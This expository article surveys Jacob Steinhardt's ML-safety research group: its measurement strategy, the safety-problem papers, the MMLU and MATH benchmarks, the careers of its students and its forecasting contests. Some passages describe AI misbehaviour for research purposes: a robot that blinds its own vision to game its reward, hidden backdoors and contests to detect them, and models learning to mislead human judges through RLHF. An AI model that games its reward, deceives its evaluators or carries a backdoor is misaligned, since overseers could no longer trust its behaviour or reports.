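# Jacob Steinhardt's research group: its strategy for machine-learning safety, its influence and its track record

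## The group, its strategy and the people it trained

Jacob Steinhardt is an associate professor of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley. His research group works on machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Much of its work is in ML safety, machine-learning research that aims to make AI systems less hazardous, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but severe ones. Steinhardt also runs Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems. He founded it with Sarah Schwettmann, a research scientist at MIT. It launched in October 2024, according to the biographical page *Jacob Steinhardt* from the Singapore Conference on AI.

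Outside the field, people mostly know the group for two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let researchers compare AI models. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), from 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. MATH, from 2021, has competition mathematics problems with worked solutions. Both measure capabilities (what a model can do) rather than safety. Capability benchmarks are a slightly odd thing for a safety group to build, but Steinhardt's view of how a research field prepares for danger explains the choice.

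In a 2021 podcast interview, Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, Steinhardt recalled choosing machine learning for graduate school in 2011 because he thought anything smarter than humans would matter enormously, though he hadn't decided whether it would be good or bad. He took his doctorate at Stanford and spent its last years on robustness, which is how well a model keeps working on unusual or deliberately misleading inputs. He then spent four months at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and six at OpenAI. His time at OpenAI made him much keener on large experiments, because effects that appear at large scale are often absent at small scale. He started at Berkeley about six months before the COVID-19 pandemic.

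### Measuring before the crisis

Statements that Steinhardt and his co-authors made between 2016 and 2021 add up to a four-step plan. Researchers would first turn worries about AI into measurable problems, then present those problems so that the machine-learning field accepts them as normal work. That acceptance would draw in more researchers and students, and by the time a crisis came, the larger field would have methods and warning signs ready. Steinhardt gives his own shorter version in his Future of Life Institute profile, where he says the world needs better forecasts of AI capabilities, better tools for understanding and aligning AI systems (getting them to do what people intend), and a community of researchers, engineers and policymakers ready to respond.

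Steinhardt's model for this measurement was climate science, where scientists tracked global temperatures for a long time before heat waves and fires became regular events. In the Imbue interview he said those measurements gave people grounds to act early and allowed later disasters to count as evidence, since without a record of a rising trend few people would have connected one bad fire season with the next. He wanted the same for AI: reliable measures of whatever might go wrong, forecasts of how they would move, and enough understanding of the mechanism to tell whether change would be smooth or sudden. Sudden jumps in capability worried him more, because smooth improvement is predictable. On this view, testing what models can do contributes to safety, which is how MMLU fits the programme.

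The comparison is weak in one respect, because a company can train its models towards a published test, whereas watching a thermometer does not change its reading.

The case for preparing early came partly from the pandemic. In March 2020 Steinhardt dropped most of his machine-learning work for three months to work on COVID-19. He found so many others doing the same that the best ideas did not clearly stand out in time. He concluded that the people who mattered were those who had laid the groundwork beforehand, such as the researchers who had spent a decade on mRNA vaccines. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which Steinhardt co-wrote, also argues for early preparation, but on engineering grounds. It cites a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions are made early in a system's development.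 It adds that regulators can demand more, and intrude less, if researchers have already built solutions to point to. The 75% figure comes from aircraft procurement, and applying it to machine learning is an assumption.

Steinhardt framed the fear of disobedient machines as a problem of robustness, which machine-learning researchers already studied. A system could learn what people want from data, as it learns everything else, but he argued that feedback on human values is scarcer than the observations that correct a system's mistakes about the world. It is scarcer still when the system is smarter than the people judging it or acts too fast for them. Such a system may behave well in the situations it trained on and badly in new ones.

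The group applied the method in its work on robustness. Researchers had disagreed about what, if anything, makes models more robust. Hendrycks, Steinhardt and eleven co-authors built three new benchmarks, which by Steinhardt's account doubled the number available, and used them to test seven hypotheses from the literature.

He was nevertheless wary of datasets, saying in the interview that a dataset succeeds only if other researchers find it interesting enough to compete on. He expected to keep collecting phenomena, meaning patterns in how models behave. He cited adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong. Researchers found those by querying existing models in a new way, and the finding would have been valuable even if nobody had competed on it.

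Steinhardt most wanted to measure deception. A system that learns from human approval has an incentive to produce what looks good to its judges, which may not be what serves them. He proposed an experiment that varies how long people think before judging. A news feed could learn from clicks after one second, from readers' opinions after 30 seconds of thought, or from their opinions a week later, when they may have noticed that a story was fake. The experiment would test whether a system trained on quick judgements still satisfies the slow ones, and how that changes as models get smarter. In 2021 he thought nobody had a good measure of this. ML Anthology's publication list *Steinhardt, Jacob* includes a 2025 paper he wrote with eight others, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF is training on human feedback).

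### Two lists of problems

Steinhardt co-wrote the two papers that did the most to turn safety worries into research tasks. One of them, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), had six authors: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who contributed equally as lead authors, Steinhardt (then at Stanford), Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané.

Public discussion at the time dwelt on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought that one could discuss the danger productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them invited imprecise speculation. They wrote instead about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, and sorted them by where the design goes wrong. A fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates all five of their problems:

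- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster route.
- Reward hacking: rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it must learn to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, although people can check its choices only occasionally.
- Safe exploration: it may try out mopping strategies, but must never try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
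- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office turn dangerous on a factory floor.

The section on side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows how a worry can be turned into a research problem. The worry is that a designer cannot list everything, such as a vase, that a robot should avoid breaking. One remedy is to penalise the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the environment's present state, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀, but a robot with this penalty would resist all change, including changes that other people make. A better version compares the future under the robot's own plan with the future under a passive plan, π_null, in which it does nothing, so that the robot is penalised only for changes it causes. But doing nothing is hardly passive if the robot is holding a heavy box, so "Concrete Problems" suggests starting from a plan already known to be safe and improving on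 it. It also considers penalising influence itself, using an information-theoretic quantity called empowerment, which measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. This falls short because a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only a single bit. None of these proposals solves the problem, but they give a graduate student a formula, a known flaw and something to try next, in keeping with the paper's stated aim of presenting problems "ready for experimentation today".

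Dan Hendrycks, who was then Steinhardt's student, wrote the 2021 list with Steinhardt, Nicholas Carlini of Google and Schulman of OpenAI. They widened the subject from accidents to four areas, which they called robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety means using machine learning to protect the setting AI operates in, for instance by patching insecure code or improving the forecasts that governments rely on. Recent progress had also created new problems, above all abilities that large models develop without being trained for them. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had learned arithmetic this way.

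For each problem, the paper gives a motivation and then directions for research. One problem is detecting hidden functions, such as a face-recognition gate secretly trained to open for anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. The paper suggests a contest in which some teams plant such backdoors and others look for them, so that detection methods are tested on flaws known to exist. It suggests the same approach for hazardous abilities in general, with researchers planting one and then checking whether the detector finds it.

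An appendix takes up the question of which problem to choose. The authors score twelve problems from one to three on three scales. For importance, one means that progress reduces the risk of catastrophes, and three that it directly reduces the risk of the more plausible permanent ones. For neglect, one means that the problem is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, and three that few papers on it appear there. For tractability, one means that even a large effort would probably not bear much fruit yet, and three that there is obvious low-hanging fruit. A few of the scores:

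| Problem | Importance | Neglect | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection (flagging unusual inputs or misuse) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Machine learning for cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Value clarification (helping people work out what they ought to value) | 2 | 3 | 1 |

These are the four authors' judgements, and they call the result a rough sketch. They define the levels but describe no procedure for assigning them. They also caution that newcomers may do more good on popular "shovel-ready" problems, where work can begin at once, than on problems that still await a conceptual breakthrough. They add that the whole community should not follow the scores in the same way, or the neglected problems will suddenly become crowded.

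The advice to newcomers makes sense for people who want a field to grow, because a student needs a result within a year or two. But it conflicts with the neglect score, which favors problems that few people work on. Adversarial robustness, the least neglected problem in the table, is easy for newcomers to start on. If researchers recruit students through tractable problems, many people may end up working on whatever is tractable.

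### Engineering and Philosophy

Steinhardt took up a version of that difficulty in a series of essays in 2022. He distinguished two ways of thinking about the risks of future systems, which he called the Engineering and Philosophy approaches. The Engineering approach starts from existing systems and looks for problems that are already serious, or that are minor now but likely to grow. The Philosophy approach starts from the limiting case of very advanced systems and can use thought experiments, such as Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that harms everyone in its pursuit of making paperclips.

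The two camps agree that badly specified goals are a problem but disagree about what to do about it. An engineer sees a self-driving car's failures on unfamiliar roads as a central example of poor robustness, whereas a philosopher tends to expect more data to fix them and worries about settings where humans could not supply the right data even in principle. According to Steinhardt, committed engineers find the philosophers confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers regard most engineering work as at best irrelevant to long-term safety. If the philosophers are right, people recruited through the two problem lists have been working on the wrong tasks.

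Steinhardt said he had begun mostly on the Engineering side, and he came to think that neither approach was adequate alone. He argued for giving Philosophy more weight as an engineer would, from the evidence that machine learning has repeatedly changed in kind as it grew in scale. One of his examples is "grokking": on certain artificial mathematics problems, a network gets every training example right after 1,000 steps of training but fails almost every new one until somewhere around 100,000 steps, when it starts getting those right too. He listed four such shifts, dating them to about 1995, about 2015, 2020 and 2021. Someone who predicts by extending trends should therefore expect trends to break, and needs another source of ideas about what comes next. He admitted that selection and recency probably skewed his list. He also held, against the Philosophy side, that findings from present systems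 generalise surprisingly far, so well-chosen experiments remain worth doing.

A commenter objected that Steinhardt had given no example of the Philosophy side making better predictions, and that all his evidence of sudden change came from the Engineering side. The commenter said the essay showed at most that such changes are hard to predict. Steinhardt replied that he had not claimed either approach was superior. He thought most machine-learning researchers weight their predictions about 95% to empirical work and 5% to philosophy, and he recommended something closer to half and half. He put himself at 70–30, considered 30–70 reasonable too, and thought only the extremes were unjustifiable.

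The reply answers one criticism but not the more important one. A record of thought experiments that anticipated something the trend lines missed would support a move as large as 5% to 50%, but four broken trends do not amount to such a record. Still, the exchange shows that the group had thought through its preference for measurable problems, and that Steinhardt did not think measurement was enough.

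### Transluce

Transluce continues the measuring programme outside the university. In its founding letter, Steinhardt and Schwettmann argued that companies cannot be the main judges of their own systems' safety, because they have conflicting commercial interests. They said the tools for this work must be open, so that outsiders can check and use them, and scalable. In practice, scalability means using AI to examine AI, since people cannot read all the data that go into a model or all the numbers inside it. Part of this work is interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

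The founders planned to start with public work on models whose parameters anyone can download, and then to work with leading AI companies and governments to bring private assessments up to the same standard. The second stage complicates their independence, because the companies own the most capable models and an outside examiner depends on them for access to the internals.

AI2050, a fellowship programme, made Steinhardt an early-career fellow in 2023 for a project on using language models to find failures in other models, as he explains in AI2050's *Community Perspective*. He and Schwettmann also take on trainees together through MATS, a research-mentoring programme, whose page *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt* describes their projects. He has also helped to organise workshops and reading groups on AI safety. In its fundraising appeal, Transluce tells donors that Steinhardt "wrote" *Concrete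 Problems in AI Safety* and "designed MMLU". But he was one of six authors of *Concrete Problems* and the last-named of seven on the MMLU paper, which listed Hendrycks first. In the 2021 interview, Steinhardt gave Hendrycks most of the credit for the group's datasets.

### Where the students went

Hendrycks and colleagues ended their appendix by saying that, whichever safety problems prove essential, success depends on a large and capable research community. By that standard, the people a group trains matter as much as its papers.

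Hendrycks stayed in safety and moved towards advocacy. He writes for the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. In November, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* on a public statement the center had organised against the AI company Anthropic.

Collin Burns, second author of MMLU, was a Berkeley doctoral student working with Steinhardt and Dan Klein, according to the introduction to the interview *Collin Burns on Alignment Research*. He then went to OpenAI, where he was a main contributor to a study of whether a weak supervisor can draw out a stronger model's abilities, a stand-in for humans supervising machines more capable than they are. He was at Anthropic from December 2024. In 2026 the US Commerce Department picked him to lead its Center for AI Standards and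 Innovation, the government's AI safety body, and then replaced him with Chris Fall. Accounts of the reversal differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a department official who thanked Burns and said the department had chosen another direction while he was still joining. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* relays a *Washington Post* report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Burns's website lists his papers but no current employer.

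Erik Jones also went to Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's fellowship page *Erik Jones* names him as Steinhardt's doctoral student, and the Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik Jones* (2025) listed him as a researcher at Anthropic in April 2025. His 2026 papers in dblp's bibliography *Erik Jones* are about extracting harmful abilities from models with safeguards and testing a model's character, so he still works on safety.

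Alexander Wei is the clear example of a collaborator who went on to work on AI capabilities. Wei wrote several papers with Steinhardt between 2021 and 2024, including a 2023 study of why language models' safety training fails. Wei then worked at OpenAI on a model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Wei told Scientific American that the aim was general-purpose AI, with methods that would carry over to other domains.

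Two more are harder to place. Ruiqi Zhong wrote eight papers with Steinhardt between 2021 and 2025, many of them on getting language models to describe patterns in data, but ML Anthology lists only co-authors, so it doesn't show where he works. Zitong Yang, who worked with Steinhardt at Berkeley, has been a doctoral student in statistics at Stanford since 2022. Yang describes his work as solving problems an AI engineer might care about in ways a statistician would prefer.

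Of these six, three went into safety work and one into capabilities, with two unclear. People who once wrote papers together would now disagree about which of their careers count as a gain for safety. Jones, and Burns for a time, did their research at Anthropic, which builds some of the most powerful models in the world. Hendrycks's organisation promoted a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build what it warns about, and announced it under the heading *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

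The list also doesn't show how much the group changed anyone. These six stand out because they did well, and Steinhardt has had dozens of other co-authors. Students already interested in safety also had good reason to choose this group. Hendrycks was building datasets before Steinhardt arrived at Berkeley, and had his own fellowships from the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy. Hendrycks also influenced Steinhardt, who predicted in 2021 that he would probably stop collecting datasets once Hendrycks graduated, because he would have no other student who wanted to do it. Their last joint papers in ML Anthology date from 2022. Estimating what these six people did differently because of the group would require a comparison, for instance with applicants whom Steinhardt narrowly turned down.

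## How widely MMLU and MATH are used

Steinhardt gives Hendrycks most of the credit for the group's datasets, and the record supports this. Before Steinhardt reached Berkeley, Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich had built a well-known test of how image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures. The MATH and MMLU papers both list Hendrycks first, Burns second and Steinhardt last. Three of MMLU's seven authors, including Burns, were at other universities when it appeared. Speaking to Imbue about a third dataset, of moral judgements, Steinhardt estimated that at least 70% of the work was deciding what the tasks should be, and gave Hendrycks and Burns basically all the credit for that.

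### How MMLU works

By 2020 language models were outgrowing tests about as fast as researchers could write them. The best models passed human scores on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, within a year, and took little longer to do the same on its harder successor. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) argued that such tests didn't cover most of what models had read about. Developers were training models on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, then testing them on grammar and common sense. MMLU was designed to measure the specialised knowledge a model had gained from this text and to identify the subjects it knew poorly.

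Students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test set has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 per subject, and the rest are used as worked examples or for tuning. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. One high-school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, because the list includes both 25 and 100.

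To run the test, a researcher shows the model up to five solved questions from a subject and then a new one. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the most probable letter counts as its answer. The researcher doesn't have to train the model for the test or judge free text, which MMLU's creators considered notoriously hard to evaluate. MMLU is therefore easy to run on almost any language model, which probably helped it spread.

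MMLU's human baselines are a measured 34.5% for untrained online workers and an estimated 89.8% for experts. For the expert estimate, "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" used the 95th-percentile score of real candidates where it was available (about 87% for the medical exam) and an educated guess elsewhere. When a model is said to exceed expert level on MMLU, its measured score is therefore being compared with a partly guessed one.

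The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than chance. The largest, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model with extra training on other question sets, scored 48.9%. GPT-3's knowledge was uneven. It scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and did better at college medicine than at elementary mathematics. It could complete the rule for the order of arithmetic operations, but answered that (1 + 1) × 2 is 3. In some subjects, its average confidence differed from its accuracy by 24 percentage points.

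The paper also gave a safety reason for the test. Models did especially badly on professional law and moral scenarios, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought high scores on these subjects were crucial for aligning future systems with human values. But the score usually reported combines all the subjects, so it can rise without any improvement in these two.

Scores on MMLU climbed quickly. In the test's code repository, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) listed 60.0% for DeepMind's Gopher and 67.5% for its Chinchilla, and invited other developers to submit their scores. In June 2021 Steinhardt told Imbue that some of his work with Hendrycks was meant to forecast capabilities, and that he did not necessarily expect people to compete on it as a standard benchmark. The MMLU paper, by contrast, had predicted "an enduring and informative goalpost".

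### How MATH works

MATH tests a narrower skill, working out how to solve an unfamiliar problem. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) contrasted this with "plug-and-chug" calculation, which models could already do. They collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, across seven subjects and five difficulty levels.

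In one MATH problem, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the task is to find how many different groups of two he can choose. He can take two yellows in one way, or two different colours out of four in six ways, so the answer is 7.

On MATH, the model has to produce the answer itself, so guessing rarely works. It puts its final answer in a box, and a program compares it with the answer key, treating equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 as the same. The program doesn't check the reasoning. In one solution printed in the paper, a model reaches the correct answer, 8, through steps that make no sense.

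For a human comparison, six university students each had an hour to do 20 problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and the others got 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two top scorers had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and made two mistakes, both in arithmetic. The often-quoted human score of 90% is a rough guide, because each mistake on a 20-problem test lowers the score by five percentage points.

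The first models tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. A version of GPT-2 with 15 times as many parameters as the smallest scored only 1.5 percentage points higher. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, if this trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, and they concluded that progress would require new algorithms. Asking a model to write out its working before answering lowered its accuracy from 6.9% to 5.3%, perhaps because early mistakes led to errors in later steps.

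Each MATH problem has a full worked solution, and the dataset was released with a training collection of more than 100,000 exercises from Khan Academy, an education site, and about five million generated by software. After training on that collection, a model with 0.1 billion parameters slightly outscored one with 13 billion that had not been trained on it. Developers could therefore use the release to improve mathematical ability as well as measure it, which is relevant to the later charge that the group's benchmarks sped up progress in AI capabilities.

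### What the citation count measures

The MMLU paper had 7,014 citations in the Semantic Scholar index on 11 March 2026, according to *International Conference on Learning Representations*, a web page that ranks papers from that conference. Only three papers from the 2021 conference had more. Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICLR 2021 Paper* (2026) also ranks MMLU fourth for that year.

That is a very large number of citations for an academic paper, but it is weak evidence of a safety benefit. A citation counts the same whether it comes from a company advertising a new model's MMLU score, a researcher using the test to find a model's mistaken answers about medicine, or a critic who thinks everyone should stop using it. Most of the citations are probably there to report capabilities, since that is the most obvious reason to cite a capability test. Estimating the safety benefit would require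 sorting the citing papers by how they used the test.

### What developers advertise

Model announcements show more directly who uses the benchmarks and for what. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in each announcement and found 231. The developers included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, four Chinese companies, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

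A plain count of mentions would favour the tests preferred by whichever developer released the most models. The study instead scored each benchmark by a geometric mean:

popularity = √(number of developers × number of model releases)

A test that one developer mentions in 16 announcements scores √(1 × 16) = 4. A test that four developers mention in a total of nine announcements scores √(4 × 9) = 6, so it ranks higher despite having fewer mentions.

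MMLU ranked 10th overall and MATH tied for 11th, but the ranks vary greatly with the kind of model. Closed models run only on their developers' services, whereas anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. The study used "open-source" only for fully open models. The table gives each benchmark's rank and includes three later tests related to MMLU.

| Benchmark | Overall | Closed models | Open-weight models | Open-source models |
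|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4 | 16 | 2 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9 | 6 | 10 | – |
| MMLU | 10 | 35 | 6 | 1 |
| MATH | 11 (tied) | 24 | 11 | 2 |
| MMMLU | 11 (tied) | 8 | 19 | – |

Of the 139 models, 94 were open-weight, 35 closed and 10 open-source, so MMLU's respectable overall rank depends a lot on open-weight releases. Its first place among open-source models is based on only 10 models. Among closed models, which include many of the most capable, it had fallen to 35th. The most likely reason is that a test can't show that one leading model is better than the others when they all do well on it, though the study did not test this explanation.

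A place in the top ten is weak evidence of wide use, because developers share few benchmarks. Of the benchmarks, 63.2% were each mentioned by only one developer. AIME 2025, the most popular, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the tenth most popular appeared in only 24.5%. But MMLU and MATH had lasted longer than most, since 71.9% of the benchmarks in use were no more than about three years old.

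The study covers one year and leaves out technical papers and model cards, where developers describe a model's properties and risks. A company may also run MMLU internally without mentioning it to customers. The ranks therefore show which scores developers chose to advertise.

GPQA Diamond, the second most popular benchmark, shows that a test's original purpose does little to determine how people use it. Its creators wanted hard questions for experiments on scalable oversight, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Baack and colleagues point out that companies now present GPQA scores as evidence of their models' capabilities. Since even a test built for safety research can become advertising, a general knowledge test like MMLU was likely to be used that way too.

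### Wrong answers and leaked questions

Leading models now score above 90% on both MMLU and MATH, so the benchmarks do little to distinguish between them. At that level, mistakes in the tests start to affect scores more than chance does.

With 14,079 questions, chance has little effect on a model's score. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, the standard error of its score (the typical random error from drawing these questions and not others) is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 14,079), or about a quarter of a percentage point.

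Suppose that 3% of the answer keys are wrong. Model A answers 93% of the sound questions correctly and gives the true answer to the faulty ones, which is marked as a mistake, so it scores 90.2%. Model B answers only 91% of the sound questions correctly but has memorised the faulty keys, so it scores 91.3%. The worse model scores higher by more than a percentage point, over four times the standard error. This is an extreme case, and if both models treated the faulty questions alike, the errors would lower the maximum achievable score without changing the ranking. But adding more questions with the same share of faulty keys would reduce only the random error, not the error caused by the faulty keys.

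Some of MMLU's answer keys are wrong, and Baack and colleagues say it has a substantial number of errors. Gema and colleagues wrote a paper about the problem, *Are We Done with MMLU?*, which Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks eighth among the most influential papers of the 2025 conference where it appeared.

Memorisation like Model B's is also a real possibility. Researchers call it contamination when a model has seen the test questions during training. The MMLU paper includes a check for this. If GPT-3 had memorised questions, they should have been unusually predictable to it, and it should have answered them unusually well. But across subjects, predictability and accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.43 with no worked examples and −0.56 with some). Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had not memorised their exact questions, and added that most came from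 documents or sites that keep questions and answers on separate pages.

The check is reassuring about GPT-3 but nearly useless for later models. It compares whole subjects, so it could miss a few memorised questions within one. More importantly, GPT-3 finished training before MMLU went online as a single file, and anyone who has gathered training text from the web since then may have picked it up. Many of MATH's problems were already online when it was released, on a website that its paper names. AIME 2025, which comes from the same annual competition that supplied some of MATH, has an advantage here because its problems were new that year.

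MATH is also less legally secure than a test written from scratch, because contest organisers wrote its problems. In January 2025 the hosting site Hugging Face disabled the dataset, citing a copyright takedown notice from Art of Problem Solving, the education company whose website has many of the original problems.

### The successors

Other groups made the tests that have largely replaced MMLU. A team led from the University of Waterloo in Canada built MMLU-Pro. They added six plausible wrong options to the usual four, so guessing yields an average of 10% on ten-option questions, compared with 25% on four-option ones. They also included more college-level problems that need reasoning as well as recall. OpenAI released MMMLU, a professional translation of MMLU's test questions into 14 languages, according to the score-tracking site LLM Stats. Translation makes the test useful to far more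 people, but it carries over any errors in the answer key that the translators did not correct.

Humanity's Last Exam is more closely tied to MMLU, because Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika co-authored both. It was not a project of Steinhardt's group. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, and Scale AI produced it with a large group of outside contributors. *Nature* published it in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues). Its creators meant it to be the last broad academic test of its kind with definite answers. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions.

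The problem with the new exam's answers is worse than the few per cent in the example above. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers (±3.7 points). Developers still cited the exam afterwards. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of its mentions in 2025 model announcements came after that review.

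## How its forecasting and interpretability work was tested and taken up

Steinhardt wanted MMLU and MATH partly for forecasting, and in August 2021 his group commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. A third, Something Something v2, tests whether a model can recognise what is happening in short videos. The fourth measures robustness, meaning how well a classifier labels small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, after an attacker has altered the pixels to mislead it.

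Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four years. With 60 to 70 people taking part, this averaged about $20 per person for each forecast. Forecasters gave probability distributions as well as best guesses, so the group could check their calibration (whether events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied).

### The first results

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
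|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% chance of containing them. Two misses out of four is poor, though the misses were not independent, since better language models raised both scores. The forecasters had expected a MATH score of 52% by 2025, and models came within two points of that three years early.

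Steinhardt had not registered a forecast, but he had called the 2025 figure wild and thought it too high. At least one person had told the group that MATH was pointless because models were so far from solving it. Later that year, Steinhardt discussed the episode at a workshop on mathematical reasoning in AI (*Has Progress on Math been Surprising*, 2022).

The size of the error was partly a coincidence of timing. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematics, raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the forecasts would have been too high. Measuring once a year shows little about how performance changes in between, which is a problem for a research group that worries most about sudden jumps.

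The Hypermind forecasts may have suffered from low pay and a clumsy interface that limited how wide some distributions could be, but these problems don't explain everything. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Steinhardt found the robustness result worrying because capabilities seemed to be advancing quickly while a safety property lagged. But this was a single robustness test, and the result was 3.8 points below the forecast, within the range the forecasters had thought plausible.

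### Steinhardt's own forecasts

In July 2022 Steinhardt published probability forecasts for the record scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks as of June 2023. The MATH record that June was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU record was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Both results were near the middle of his forecasts, but Steinhardt pointed out that there were only two of them. They would also fit a forecaster whose ranges were too wide.

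The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated MMLU again. Their median forecast was 72.5%, though by his estimate, combining the strengths of two models that already existed would have given 74.2%. One participant sat out the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

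Steinhardt also compared these forecasts with those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants, who included experts in fields such as AI and superforecasters (generalists with proven forecasting records), predicted MATH and MMLU scores for 2024 and 2030. Those scores were not yet known when Steinhardt made the comparison in 2023, so he judged the predictions against newer forecasts from Metaculus.

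The outcome should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile only 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the AI experts'. For MATH, it gave chances of 25% and 15%, and a 7% chance that the result would exceed Steinhardt's own 95th percentile. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the AI experts, the superforecasters and Hypermind. That ranking is provisional at best, because he was judging his own forecasts along with the others.

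The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the overall result doesn't show which group was better on AI.

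The 2024 and 2025 rounds are less well documented, partly because people disagreed about which results counted. In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code, above the AI experts' median forecast of 80% for 2024. Someone who had helped collect MATH's human scores objected that a short program can try a thousand options, and that the competitions ban calculators. Others saw nothing in Metaculus's question that excluded the result. Metaculus's *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed in June 2025 and was scheduled to resolve that August.

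The contest influenced other forecasters. One participant in the persuasion tournament cited its first results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Forecasting benchmark scores has since become fairly common. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median forecasts with outcomes on five newer benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%. The survey resembles Steinhardt's contest, but that alone doesn't show that the contest inspired it.

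### Teaching language models to forecast

The group also tried to automate forecasting. In 2022 it released Autocast, a set of past forecasting competition questions and dated news articles, so researchers could show a model only what people knew at the time. The group's system answered 65.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.8% for the human crowd.

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, came much closer. Steinhardt was the last of the four authors, all at Berkeley. Their system first gathers news by having a language model break the question into smaller ones and write search queries, so that a question about an election also prompts searches on campaign finances and the economy. A cheaper model then rates each article's relevance from its title and opening words, discards those with low ratings and summarises the rest.

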